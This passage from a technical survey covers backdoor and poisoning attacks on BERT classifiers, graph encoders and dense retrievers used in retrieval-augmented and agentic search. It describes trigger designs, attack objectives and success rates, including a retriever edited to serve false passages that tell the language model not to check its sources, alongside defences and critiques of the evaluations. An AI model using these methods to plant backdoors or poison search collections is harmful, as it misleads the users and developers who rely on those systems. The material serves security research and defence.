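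Yan and colleagues tested four language models on classification and text generation in six languages. They report attack success near 100%, an average time of 0.53 seconds, and clean accuracy up to 3.2% better than with competing attacks. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the backdoor persisted better than those of competing methods. The attacker in these tests is a malicious provider who controls all the training data and the whole training process, far more than Yang and colleagues needed for their single row.

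Everyday triggers also have a drawback for the attacker. If any sentence containing the word "lorry" can set off the backdoor, ordinary users or a developer whose test set includes the word may discover it by accident.

### Searching a model for triggers

The simplest search for triggers tests every word in the vocabulary. Kurita and colleagues inserted each word into sample texts and measured how often it changed the label to a given class. Rare words that almost always did so were suspicious. The triggers stood out in the sentiment and toxicity models but were harder to pick out in the spam model, where the attack had worked less well. Yang and colleagues recommend nearly the same test. With 30,000 words and 100 sentences, it takes 3 million predictions, which is practical for a small classifier.

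Triggers made of several tokens make this search much harder. BERT splits "uw", one of Shen and colleagues' triggers, into two tokens. The first token alone never activated the backdoor, however often they inserted it. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 900 million ordered pairs, far too many to test one by one.

*Patronus* (2025) presents a more efficient search for the triggers of fixed-vector backdoors and compares it with *LMSanitator*, an earlier defence. The table shows the percentage of planted triggers each method found and the hours it took. The first attack is by Zhang and colleagues. The other two are versions of Shen and colleagues' attack, and the last one uses the eight-combination scheme.

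| Attack | Patronus, token triggers | LMSanitator, token triggers | Patronus, word triggers | LMSanitator, word triggers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100.0 (12.2 h) | 84.5 (4.1 h) | 86.3 (14.9 h) | 66.3 (4.8 h) |
| Shen and colleagues, first version | 100.0 (31.1 h) | 70.2 (12.3 h) | 77.0 (31.3 h) | 42.0 (9.7 h) |
| Shen and colleagues, second version | 98.9 (31.8 h) | 83.3 (12.2 h) | 83.6 (31.6 h) | 53.2 (9.4 h) |

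Patronus took about three times as long as LMSanitator in this setting, but the extra time doesn't explain the whole difference. In a faster setting, Patronus took about as long as LMSanitator and still found between 90.5% and 95.4% of the token triggers. Whole-word triggers were still harder for both methods to find. If an attacker has planted nine triggers and the search finds 77% of them, about two are left, and each may still control a label.

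A defender can also inspect incoming texts instead of the model. ONION, a method that Luong and Chen describe, removes words that sharply raise a text's perplexity. That should work against "cf" in the middle of a film review, but a company name or book title could pass as ordinary writing.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

Zhang and colleagues tried three general repairs on their own poisoned BERT. The first resets and retrains the layer that produces the summary vector. The second, distillation, uses another network to guide the poisoned one during fine-tuning. The third, fine-pruning, removes neurons that stay inactive on clean texts, on the theory that the backdoor depends on them, and then fine-tunes the rest. The table gives the attack success rate for each target label.

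| Repair | Positive | Negative | Toxic | Not toxic | Spam | Not spam |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100.0 | 93.0 | 99.9 | 91.9 | 99.2 | 92.5 |
| Reset summary layer | 58.0 | 7.2 | 26.6 | 75.9 | 26.7 | 1.9 |
| Distillation | 100.0 | 99.7 | 10.7 | 62.6 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Fine-pruning | 8.7 | 12.5 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

Fine-pruning worked best and lowered the clean scores by at most 1.2 points. Some of the attack's remaining "successes" are ordinary mistakes that a clean model would also make. However, Zhang and colleagues tried removing between 10% and 60% of the neurons and chose the proportion that best resisted the attack while preserving clean performance. A real defender doesn't know the triggers and couldn't choose the proportion this way, so the table's results are probably close to the best that pruning could do against this attack.

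For models that generate text, the 2026 survey describes a defence called BEEAR, which alternates between two steps. It first looks for a change to the model's internal embeddings that brings out harmful behaviour across many different texts, as a trigger would. It then trains the model to answer safely even when that change is present, using a separate set of examples to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. The defender does not have to find the trigger but must know what kind of behaviour to look for. A search for harmful behaviour could miss a backdoor that makes the model praise a certain company.

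### Checking where a file came from

Kurita and colleagues recommend checksums, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that trusted publishers sign their models digitally. Neither measure helps if the original publisher is the attacker or unknowingly started from someone else's poisoned weights.

A developer who has a clean copy of the same encoder can compare the two embedding tables row by row, and a single altered row would be obvious. The comparison may also work on a fine-tuned classifier, because fine-tuning should change the rows for rare words very little. A large difference in the row for "cf" would be hard to explain by fine-tuning alone.

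Comparing only the embedding table with the original would not reveal a fixed-vector backdoor in the layers above it. Shen and colleagues replaced the embedding table of their poisoned BERT with the original one, and triggered texts still produced the same outputs, with a cosine similarity of 1.00. When they put the poisoned table under clean layers, the backdoor disappeared. A developer would therefore have to compare all the weights, which is simple for an exact copy but uninformative for a model that its publisher has deliberately retrained for medicine or law.

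Shen and colleagues also uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face to test whether the site would block them. They labelled the models as backdoored so that nobody would use them by mistake. Hugging Face published the models for anyone to download, and the company confirmed that the threat was serious. Zhang and colleagues' poisoned BERT was also available there, so Shen and colleagues could test it. The uploads show that an attacker could distribute such a file, but neither paper reports a victim who unknowingly used one. By 2023, according to *LMSanitator*, the site held more than 60,000 models, too many for its staff to review one by one.

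## Backdoors in pretrained graph encoders, from 2021

Unlike a DeepWalk table, a graph encoder works on graphs that were not in its training data. A chemist with few labelled molecules can download an encoder pretrained on many unlabelled ones and add a small classifier. An attacker who publishes a poisoned encoder can therefore affect users whose graphs the attacker has never seen, much as a poisoned BERT can affect users who apply it to different texts.

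### Message passing, pretraining and prompts

Most graph encoders use message passing. Every node starts with a vector of features, which might describe an atom or summarise a paper's abstract. In each layer, the encoder combines a node's vector with those of its neighbours and applies trained weights. After two layers, a node's vector depends on everything within two steps of it. Pooling all the node vectors gives a vector for the whole graph.

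Suppose a layer averages a node's features with those of its neighbours. If a node and its three neighbours all have the features (1, 0), the node's new vector is also (1, 0). An attacker who connects one extra node with the features (−1, 4) changes the average to (0.6, 0.8). If the original node has 99 neighbours instead of three, the average moves only to (0.98, 0.04). An attacker who also controls the encoder's weights can train them to respond strongly to the extra node even when the original node has many neighbours.

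Contrastive pretraining needs no labels. It makes two altered copies of each graph, for example by deleting a few edges, and trains the encoder to give copies of the same graph similar vectors and copies of different graphs dissimilar ones.

As with language models, users can also freeze the encoder and train only a prompt, often on a few labelled examples. The prompt may be a small graph attached to the input, a vector added to every node's features, or a vector that rescales the node vectors before pooling. A graph foundation model is an encoder pretrained on a broad range of graphs. Users adapt it to their own tasks with prompts or fine-tuning.

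### Subgraphs as triggers

The trigger for a graph backdoor is usually a small subgraph with its own nodes, edges and features. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), one early attack generated its trigger with a random-graph model. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025) describes Motif-Backdoor, which instead chooses a small pattern of edges after analysing which patterns occur in the data.

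Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, a paper published at a security conference the following year, attacked pretrained encoders. Their attacker changes an encoder's weights without knowing which classifier the user will add or how the user will fine-tune the system. The attack therefore aims at the encoder's output vectors and tries to make two quantities small:

- the average distance between f(G with trigger) and f(G′)
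- the average distance between f(G) and f₀(G)

Here f is the altered encoder and f₀ is the original. In the first quantity, G is a graph from any other class and G′ is a graph from the target class. Optimizing it gives a toxic molecule that contains the trigger, for example, a vector like that of a harmless one. Optimizing the second quantity keeps the vectors of ordinary graphs where they were.

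The trigger also adapts to each input. A small network takes the part of the graph that the attacker will replace as input and generates new edges and features for it. To keep the change small, the attack replaces the part of the graph that already looks most like the trigger. The survey *Graph Neural Backdoor* (2024) explains that when the target is a node instead of a whole graph, the attack aims to misclassify every node within K steps of the trigger, where K is the number of layers.

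The attack succeeded on more than 91.4% of triggered graphs and lowered accuracy by less than 1.4%. For single nodes, the success rate was at least 69.1%. On encoders that other researchers had pretrained on several tasks at once, the success rate exceeded 96.4%. Xi and colleagues suggest that encoders that transfer better may also be more vulnerable.

However, the attacker in these tests had labelled examples from the user's task. Often 1% of the user's training data was enough, but without any examples the attacker would not know where the target class lies.

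### From contrastive pretraining to graph prompts

In 2023, Zhang, Chen and colleagues published GCBA, which extended the attack to contrastive pretraining. It trains the encoder to give triggered inputs the same vector as a chosen class. The attacker doesn't need labels for the pretraining data, but must know which class to target in the user's task.

Lyu, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning*, removed this requirement with an attack called CrossBA. The trigger consists of three nodes, all connected to one another, and the attacker links one of them to a random node in the input. For each pretraining graph G and trigger Δ, the attack minimises

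−sim(E(G + Δ), E(Δ)) + λ · sim(E(G + Δ), E(G))

E is the encoder, sim is the similarity of two vectors, and λ sets the balance. The first term moves the triggered graph's vector towards that of the trigger alone, and the second moves it away from the vector of the same graph without the trigger. Further terms preserve the encoder's normal behaviour and make the trigger's features resemble those of ordinary nodes.

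Lyu and colleagues tested the attack under five kinds of difference between pretraining and use. In the mildest, the user's data came from the same source but had a different distribution. Others included using an encoder pretrained on Amazon products to classify academic papers, and using one pretrained on whole graphs to classify single nodes. The attack's success rate exceeded 85% in all five settings, and clean accuracy fell by less than six percentage points. Their theoretical analysis suggests that prompts, which help the encoder's knowledge carry over to new tasks, also help the backdoor carry over.

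As with the fixed-vector backdoors in BERT, all triggered inputs may end up in one class, but that class may not be the one the attacker wanted.

### Prototypes instead of labels

In *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) give the attacker many possible target embeddings instead of one. Their attack, GFM-BA, selects 500 vectors from the nodes of the pretraining graphs to use as prototypes. It starts with an arbitrary vector and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. Among the points 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10 on a line, starting from 0, it would pick 10 and then 5. Spreading out the prototypes makes it more likely that at least one will fall in each class of a future task.

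A small network then generates a trigger for any combination of target node and prototype. The trigger again has three connected nodes, all with the same features. Training rewards the network for bringing the triggered node's vector close to the prototype and for making the trigger's features resemble the target node's.

The third aim is for the backdoor to survive fine-tuning. The attack blends pairs of pretraining graphs to imitate unseen graphs, and estimates which encoder weights matter most on the blends, since fine-tuning is likely to change those weights most. It adds random noise to these weights in five copies of the encoder and trains the network to produce triggers that work well, and about equally, on all five.

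The attacker tries a few triggers on the finished system and keeps one that produces the desired label. Luo and colleagues suggest that someone could publish dummy papers that cite a target paper and watch its position on a public ranking. They don't measure how many attempts this takes. If the prototypes were divided evenly among seven classes, random choices would take seven attempts on average to hit the right class.

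They tested the attack on three graph foundation models and five graphs. For each test, they pretrained the model on four graphs and used the fifth, with five labelled examples per class, as the user's task. The table shows the success rates in percent for the GCOPE model. In the "any class" columns, the model only has to assign all triggered nodes to the same wrong class.

| Test graph | Classes | CrossBA, any class | CrossBA, chosen class | GFM-BA, any class | GFM-BA, chosen class |
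|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 7 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 100.00 | 90.40 |
| CiteSeer | 6 | 100.00 | 16.67 | 100.00 | 89.06 |
| PubMed | 3 | 100.00 | 33.33 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Photo | 8 | 74.00 | 9.25 | 93.20 | 84.53 |
| Computers | 10 | 79.80 | 7.98 | 94.40 | 78.54 |

On the other two models, GFM-BA reached the chosen class at least 93% of the time. But the comparison with CrossBA is unfair. CrossBA's rate for a chosen class is exactly its rate for any class divided by the number of classes, which is what an attacker with one trigger and no control over the label would get by chance. Shen and colleagues had already addressed the same problem in BERT by planting several triggers with different vectors, so a version of CrossBA with several triggers would be a fairer comparison.

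GFM-BA also leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, so clean accuracy can't fall and comparing the encoder with a trusted copy wouldn't reveal the attack. The method is closer to evasion, although Luo and colleagues say it activates a latent backdoor that the encoder already contains. The attacker may not need to publish the encoder, since anyone with its weights and similar graphs could train the trigger network. Training that network took between 15 and 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

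Fine-tuning the encoder lowered GFM-BA's success by 0.6 to 4 percentage points in six tests, and CrossBA's by 0.6 to 9.4. These tests counted any wrong class as a success, so they don't show whether a trigger still leads to the chosen class after fine-tuning. The users also had very few labelled examples, and more training might move the vectors further.

### A poisoned prompt for a clean model

GFM-BA sets the trigger's features directly, which an attacker often can't do in a text-attributed graph. Nodes in these graphs carry text, such as abstracts or product descriptions, and the system computes the features from it, so the attacker can change only the text.

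Xue, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors*, designed an attack on users who download a trustworthy graph foundation model and then take a ready-made prompt from someone else. Their main target was GraphCLIP, which embeds a node's neighbourhood and assigns the label whose written description has the most similar vector. The attacker can alter only the prompt, a vector that GraphCLIP adds to the features of every node.

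The DTGBA attack combines two triggers. A large language model first rewrites the target node's text to shift it towards the attacker's class. The attack then connects the node to a small subgraph whose texts come from other nodes in the same graph, so they read like ordinary entries. It alternates between training the prompt and training the subgraph selector, to push triggered nodes into the attacker's class and keep clean nodes in their own.

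With five labelled examples per class and three trigger nodes, DTGBA succeeded 94.35% of the time on Cora and 93.94% on CiteSeer. It lowered clean accuracy from 70.66% to 68.87% on Cora and from 71.75% to 69.66% on CiteSeer. The attack by Xi and colleagues, which could not set the trigger's features in this test, succeeded 71.00% and 59.97% of the time and lowered clean accuracy to 56.78% and 49.13%. With a single trigger node, DTGBA still succeeded 84.43% and 79.11% of the time.

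Most of the attack's success comes from the subgraph trigger. Adding the best kind of text trigger raised the success rate by only 1.72 points on Cora and 3.36 on CiteSeer. On G2P2, another foundation model for text-attributed graphs, DTGBA and an older attack without a text trigger both succeeded at least 95% of the time, so combining triggers made little difference.

The rewritten texts scored above 95% on an automatic measure of similarity to the originals, but a high score does not mean that a text is still accurate. In one example, the original abstract presents results of using certain cost functions to align sequences, while one rewritten version says that the paper applies case-based reasoning, which is the attacker's class. The similarity score stays high because most of the words are the same, but the paper's author would notice the false claim.

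Xue and colleagues tried two defences. One removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, and the other fine-tunes the prompt on ten clean examples per class. DTGBA++ is a variant trained with random noise in the prompt, shown here at the noise level that best survived fine-tuning. These are the success rates in percent:

| Graph and attack | No defence | Edges removed | Prompt fine-tuned |
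|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora, Xi and colleagues | 67.68 | 66.10 | 17.02 |
| Cora, DTGBA | 92.88 | 94.48 | 55.72 |
| Cora, DTGBA++ | 98.63 | 98.95 | 72.81 |
| CiteSeer, Xi and colleagues | 65.36 | 69.51 | 4.62 |
| CiteSeer, DTGBA | 95.30 | 91.45 | 49.85 |
| CiteSeer, DTGBA++ | 99.68 | 93.69 | 89.45 |

A user with ten clean examples per class would be better off training a new prompt from scratch than fine-tuning the poisoned one. Because the encoder is clean in this scenario, the new prompt would contain no trace of the backdoor. Training from scratch on that many examples gave 70.80% accuracy on Cora, about three points less than fine-tuning the poisoned prompt.

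### Success rates when the model is guessing

Xue and colleagues tested transfer between datasets by training the prompt and the triggers on one graph and attacking nodes in another with the same classes. Two of the graphs contain Twitter accounts labelled as bots or humans, and the attacker wants bots to pass as humans. The comparison models are a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

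| Trained on, tested on | Model | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy after attack (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cresci-15, Twibot-20 | GraphCLIP | 56.61 | 58.39 | 97.36 |
| Cresci-15, Twibot-20 | GCN | 50.15 | 50.62 | 99.62 |
| Cresci-15, Twibot-20 | GAT | 51.00 | 51.00 | 99.80 |
| Twibot-20, Cresci-15 | GraphCLIP | 66.38 | 68.72 | 100.00 |
| Cora, CiteSeer | GraphCLIP | 64.57 | 63.37 | 88.96 |
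| CiteSeer, Cora | GraphCLIP | 51.77 | 49.27 | 86.58 |

Xue and colleagues warn that the attack's highest success rates, on the GCN and GAT when they are transferred to Twibot-20, mean little because both models are right only about half the time there. A classifier that labeled every account human would be about as accurate and would give the attacker a 100% success rate without any trigger.

The same warning applies, less strongly, to GraphCLIP's 97.36%, since its accuracy before the attack was only 56.61%. A more informative test would also measure how often the model classifies bots as human without the trigger, and compare that rate with the attack's success rate. The results between Cora and CiteSeer are better evidence of transfer, because with six classes, guessing would give an accuracy of about 17%, far below GraphCLIP's.

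### Corrupting the text and the graph together

Many foundation models for text-attributed graphs learn by alignment. A graph encoder embeds a node's neighbourhood, a language model embeds the node's text, and training brings the two vectors closer together. The language model usually stays frozen, so its vectors are fixed targets for the graph encoder.

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trojaning the Alignment* that alignment limits attacks that change only the text or only the graph. Suppose an ordinary text has the vector (1, 0) and the attacker wants to move the node's vector to (0, 1). If the attacker adds a trigger only to the graph, alignment trains the graph encoder to place the triggered neighbourhood at (1, 0), which undoes the attack. If the attacker changes only the text, nothing moves the graph vector that the model uses for its prediction.

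The first tests used CrossBA on the graph side and PoisonPrompt, an attack on language-model prompts, on the text side. The targets were GraphCLIP, G2P2 and GraphGPT, which feeds graph vectors into a large language model. On Cora and OGB-arxiv, a network of 169,343 papers, CrossBA succeeded between 25.8% and 42.7% of the time, and PoisonPrompt between 1.7% and 31.4%. Both attacks also often greatly reduced the model's accuracy. CrossBA lowered GraphCLIP's accuracy on Cora from 67.3% to 13.8%, about what guessing among seven classes would give, and PoisonPrompt lowered GraphGPT's from 92.5% to 25.5%.

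Their own attack, STAG, alters both sides so that alignment itself creates the backdoor:

1. The attacker trains a stand-in for the victim's graph encoder, along with a network that generates a trigger subgraph for each chosen node. The stand-in learns to place triggered neighbourhoods near the average text vector of the target class.
2. A language model writes five readable descriptions in the style of the target class for each chosen node. The attack gives the trigger nodes the description whose vector is closest to the planned features.
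3. The attacker adds 20 trained vectors to the input of an ordinary text encoder. With these in place, texts that contain a fixed trigger phrase get vectors close to those of the triggered neighbourhoods, while other texts keep roughly their normal positions.
4. The victim downloads the poisoned graph and the altered text encoder, then trains a new graph encoder in the usual way.

In the example, the altered text encoder places the triggered text near (0, 1). Alignment therefore trains the victim's graph encoder to place the triggered neighbourhood there too. The attacker never directly modifies the node labels or the victim's graph encoder.

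The table gives the results for GraphCLIP. Each cell shows the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, both in percent.

| Graph | Clean accuracy without attack | CrossBA | PoisonPrompt | STAG |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 67.3 | 32.2 / 13.8 | 13.4 / 49.3 | 93.2 / 68.3 |
| CiteSeer | 65.2 | 61.4 / 68.5 | 10.3 / 64.9 | 92.4 / 63.7 |
| WikiCS | 58.5 | 76.6 / 59.5 | 4.5 / 58.6 | 100.0 / 57.4 |
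| OGB-arxiv | 31.2 | 37.3 / 18.5 | 31.4 / 21.6 | 98.6 / 28.9 |

Across all three models and four graphs, STAG succeeded at least 92.4% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.4 points. CrossBA did much better on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles, and on CiteSeer than in the first test, without lowering GraphCLIP's accuracy. An attack on the graph alone can therefore work on an aligned model, though much less reliably.

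Lin and colleagues checked their explanation by comparing each triggered node's vector with the text vectors of its true class and the target class. The share of nodes closer to the target class was 6% with only the graph trigger, 5% with only the text trigger, and 97% with both. Leaving out either side's training objective greatly reduced the attack's success on CiteSeer and OGB-arxiv, and the graph objective mattered more.

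### How realistic the double access is

STAG's attacker needs the same victim to use both a poisoned graph and an altered text encoder. Lin and colleagues point out that graph datasets are often public or maintained by volunteers, and that developers download ready-made text encoders. Each kind of access is plausible, but an attacker who supplies the two separately would need some luck for one victim to use both. A developer who uses the poisoned graph with a text encoder from a trusted publisher is exposed to only half of the attack. The most likely attacker is probably a single supplier who offers a dataset with a matching encoder.

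The amount of poison is a bigger obstacle. By default, the attack poisons 40% of the training nodes and attaches eight new nodes to each. Cora has 2,708 papers, with 60% used for training, so the attacker would poison about 650 and add about 5,200 nodes, nearly twice as many as in the original graph. On OGB-arxiv, the same settings would add about 325,000. Lin and colleagues report that success on Cora and CiteSeer was already high when they poisoned 10% of the nodes, but that would still add about 1,300 nodes to Cora. A supplier could release such a graph as a new dataset, but an outsider could hardly add so many papers to an existing one unnoticed.

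The attack hides individual triggers much better than it hides how many there are. The trigger texts had an average perplexity of 58.4, compared with 53.4 for clean text, and the ONION filter removed none of their words. The attack also kept the average number of edges per node in each neighbourhood close to its original value. Anyone who compared the dataset's size with that of an earlier release would still notice the change.

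### Defences for graph encoders

Lin and colleagues tested three general defences. One cuts edges between nodes with dissimilar features, another removes the 3% of nodes that look most unusual, and the third removes the 3% of edges that fit the graph worst. STAG's average success rate over the three models was still at least 95.2% on Cora and OGB-arxiv.

These tests may have been too easy for the attack. If the defender cleans Cora after the attacker has added 5,200 nodes, removing 3% of all nodes removes fewer than 240, so even a perfect detector would leave about 95% of the trigger nodes in place. A defender who suspected poisoning on this scale would need to remove far more than 3%.

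Cutting edges between dissimilar nodes works only if the trigger differs noticeably from its neighbours. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* notes that early triggers had features unlike those of the nodes around them, but newer attacks are designed to make them similar. In one of Lyu and colleagues' tests, CrossBA succeeded more than 90% of the time after such a defence, while older attacks fell below 50%. GFM-BA still succeeded on at least 81% of nodes, counting any misclassification as a success. On Photo and Computers with GCOPE, its success rate rose to 100% after the defence, perhaps because the defence removed genuine neighbours that had been diluting the trigger's effect.

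Searching a graph encoder for its trigger is harder than searching BERT. A defender can list the words in BERT's vocabulary, but even a small subgraph can combine edges and features in a huge number of ways. Xi and colleagues add that adaptive triggers differ from one input to the next, so there may be no single pattern to find.

Checking where each component came from may help more, but which component to check depends on the attack. Comparing weights with a trusted copy would expose an encoder altered by CrossBA, if a clean copy exists. It would not detect GFM-BA or a poisoned prompt, though a user can replace the prompt by training a new one. Against GFM-BA, a system's operator could limit how quickly outsiders see the effect of new links, because the attacker has to try several triggers to find the right one.

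An operator could also classify an important node twice, with and without its most recent neighbours. If three new nodes attached by a single edge change the label of a long-established account, a person should review them before the system acts on the result. This check works whether or not the encoder is poisoned, but it offers little protection to new accounts, which have no older neighbours.

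## Text embedding models in search, from 2023

The resume search engine that Schuster and colleagues attacked used word vectors only to add words to a query. Many newer search systems depend much more on an encoder, which embeds every query and passage as a whole. A search for "stop my dog barking" can therefore find advice on "quietening a noisy puppy", even though the phrases share no words.

This method is called dense retrieval, and its encoder is called the retriever. The retriever first computes a vector for each passage in the collection, and the system stores these vectors in an index. When a query arrives, the retriever computes its vector, and the system returns the k passages whose vectors score highest against it, usually by dot product or cosine similarity. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model then writes an answer based on those passages. In agentic search,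 the language model can read the results, write a new query and search again before it answers.

### Corrupted models and poisoned collections

Researchers use "poisoning" for two different attacks on these systems. In one, the attacker corrupts the retriever, so every index built with it is also corrupted. In the other, the attacker adds hostile passages to the collection that a sound retriever searches. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, stress that their passages leave the retriever unchanged, whereas the text that Schuster and colleagues added to a training corpus changed the embedding.

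Suppose a query has the vector (1, 0), and the system ranks three passages by dot product. Passage A answers the question, B is loosely related and C is irrelevant.

| Passage | Vector | Score, no attack | Score, corrupted retriever | Score, hostile passage added |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
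| D, hostile | (2.0, 1.5) | – | – | 2.0 |

With the corrupted retriever, a trigger in the query moves the query's vector to (0, 1), so C ranks first even though the passages are unaltered. When the attacker instead adds D, the existing vectors don't change, but D outscores A. Deleting D would undo that attack, but deleting passages can't repair a corrupted retriever. In practice, a corrupted retriever may also move passage vectors, because many systems use the same network for queries and passages.

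### Backdoored retrievers

*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes a retriever that someone else downloads. The attacker has full control of the retriever's weights but can't change the victim's collection or the language model that runs the searches. The attacker trains the retriever on 27,500 ordinary examples and about 2,750 poisoned ones, in which a question containing a trigger is paired with the wrong passage, labeled as correct. The poisoned examples are 9.1% of the training data, but an attacker who does all the training doesn't need to keep that share small.

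The tests used two retrievers (E5 and Contriever), a Wikipedia collection, and 1,000 questions from each of the HotpotQA and TriviaQA datasets. In one attack, the trigger "author" made the retriever return an existing Wikipedia article about Pavia Cathedral, whatever the question. F1 here measures how well the final answer matches the correct one.

| Questions and retriever | F1, no trigger | F1, trigger | Searches per question, no trigger | Searches per question, trigger |
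|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 57.04 | 28.07 | 2.22 | 3.00 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 56.59 | 26.49 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 71.15 | 48.67 | 1.58 | 2.50 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 71.47 | 46.30 | 1.61 | 2.56 |

Repeated searches did not undo the damage. For at least 99.8% of triggered questions, the cathedral article was among the top three results in every search. When asked about the helicopter that carries the US president, the system searched three times, found the article each time and answered "Leonardo da Vinci", whom the article mentions.

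This persistence depends partly on the system's design. The retriever in these tests received the original question along with each new query, so the trigger was present every time. A system that sends only the language model's rewritten query might drop the trigger after the first search.

Another version of the attack suppressed useful passages without promoting a particular article. Triggers lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points, while scores on ordinary questions changed by less than two points in either direction. That comparison doesn't show how an inserted word affects a retriever without the backdoor, but Xu and colleagues also tested 90 unmodified questions that happened to contain "author". F1 on these was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retriever, so the backdoor caused the drop.

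An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this, because only 0.8% of TriviaQA questions contain "author". Counting how often each article appears in the results may work better against the attack that promotes one article. The backdoored retrievers returned the cathedral article for 1.8% to 2.7% of ordinary questions, which is odd for such a narrow subject, while the original retrievers returned it for none.

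A third version made the language model keep searching. At its strongest, it raised the number of searches by 78% to 88% and the time per question by 80% to 126%, so an attacker could also use a retriever to raise a victim's costs.

In earlier backdoor attacks on retrievers, the attacker often needed access to the collection as well as the retriever. According to Xu and colleagues, the BaD-DPR attack used grammatical errors as its trigger and made the retriever favour passages the attacker had inserted. In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) edited a retriever so that, for chosen questions, it returned passages with false claims along with an instruction to the language model not to check its sources. The attacker's answer appeared more than 90% of the time, and the retriever's scores on BEIR, a standard set of search tests, changed by less than 1%.

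Many search systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query with each passage on a shortlist and sorts the list again. Xu and colleagues did not test a reranker, which could move the cathedral article down but can't restore a useful passage that the retriever left off the shortlist.

### Hostile passages and their reproduction

Zhong and colleagues used the retriever's weights and a set of training questions to search for short strings of text whose vectors score highly against many questions at once. They added the strings to a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages and counted an attack on a new question as successful if at least one of the strings reached the top 20 results.

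Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reran the same code in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The table gives both papers' success rates in percent. Contriever-ms is a version of Contriever fine-tuned on search data.

| Retriever | 1 passage, 2023 | 1 passage, 2025 | 10 passages, 2023 | 10 passages, 2025 | 50 passages, 2023 | 50 passages, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
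| Contriever | 84.2 | 80.1 | 98.1 | 97.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 | 48.4 | 52.5 | 84.0 | 80.9 | 96.0 |
| DPR, one dataset | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 18.8 | 7.0 |
| DPR, several datasets | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 1.0 | 14.7 | 14.3 | 34.3 | 34.5 |

Most results held up in the reproduction, except that Contriever-ms was far more vulnerable than first reported. Li and colleagues suspected a typing error in the original figure of 0.5% and wrote to ask, but had received no reply when they published.

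The hostile passages transferred well to other collections but hardly at all to other retrievers. Fifty passages written to target Contriever on Wikipedia questions also reached the top 20 results for 94.1% of questions about finance. Between retrievers, Zhong and colleagues found success rates below 0.5% for closely related models and zero for different families. Li and colleagues tested transfer across seven retrievers, and most of the success rates were zero. This weak transfer protects a system only if the attacker doesn't know which retriever it uses, and many systems use the same few public ones.

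BM25, a standard keyword search method that scores passages by the words they share with the query, never placed a hostile passage in its top 20 in these tests.

Li and colleagues also tried the attack without any sample questions, using only passages from the collection. They added hostile passages equal to 0.01% of the collection, or about one passage in a set of debating arguments and six in a set of financial texts. The attack succeeded on more than 80% of questions with both versions of Contriever but had little effect on DPR or on Dragon+, a newer retriever.

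### Why Contriever is a poor guide

Researchers have often used Contriever to test attacks on search. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) compared nine retrievers in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* and found Contriever unusually susceptible. They concentrated on an attacker who wants to reach everyone asking about one subject, such as Harry Potter. With six of the nine retrievers, ten hostile passages in a collection of 8.8 million reached the top ten results for, on average, more than half of new questions on the subject. With Contriever, a single passage reached the top ten every time.

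The dot product is part of the explanation, because it equals the cosine similarity multiplied by the lengths of both vectors. Passage D in the example has a length of 2.5, while A's is about 0.9. D therefore scores higher than A for the query (1, 0). It also scores higher than C for the very different query (0, 1), with 1.5 against 0.9. Under cosine similarity, D would rank below A for the first query and below C for the second.

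Contriever allows such long vectors. When Li and colleagues attacked it, the vectors of hostile passages had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary ones. A hostile vector of that length needs a cosine of only 0.2 with the query to score the same as an ordinary vector with exactly the query's direction. For Dragon+, the average lengths were 70.87 and 65.65, which gives the attacker hardly any advantage.

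Retrievers that use cosine similarity differ in how easy they are to attack, even though vector length doesn't affect their scores. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that E5, which gives even unrelated texts similar vectors, was easier to attack than MiniLM, which spreads them out. If all the vectors point in roughly the same direction, one passage can lie close to many queries. They observed this correlation across a few models and left the question of cause to later work.

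Success rates measured on Contriever therefore probably exaggerate the danger to many other retrievers. But the low rates for other models in early studies may understate it, because those studies used weaker attacks. When Ben-Tov and Sharif targeted one known question at a time, the method of Zhong and colleagues put a passage in the top ten results 27% of the time with the retriever GTR-T5. Ben-Tov and Sharif's own method succeeded every time with all nine retrievers. It was much less successful in broad attacks, where 100 passages were aimed at questions on every subject. On most models, those passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of new questions.

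### From the search results to the answer

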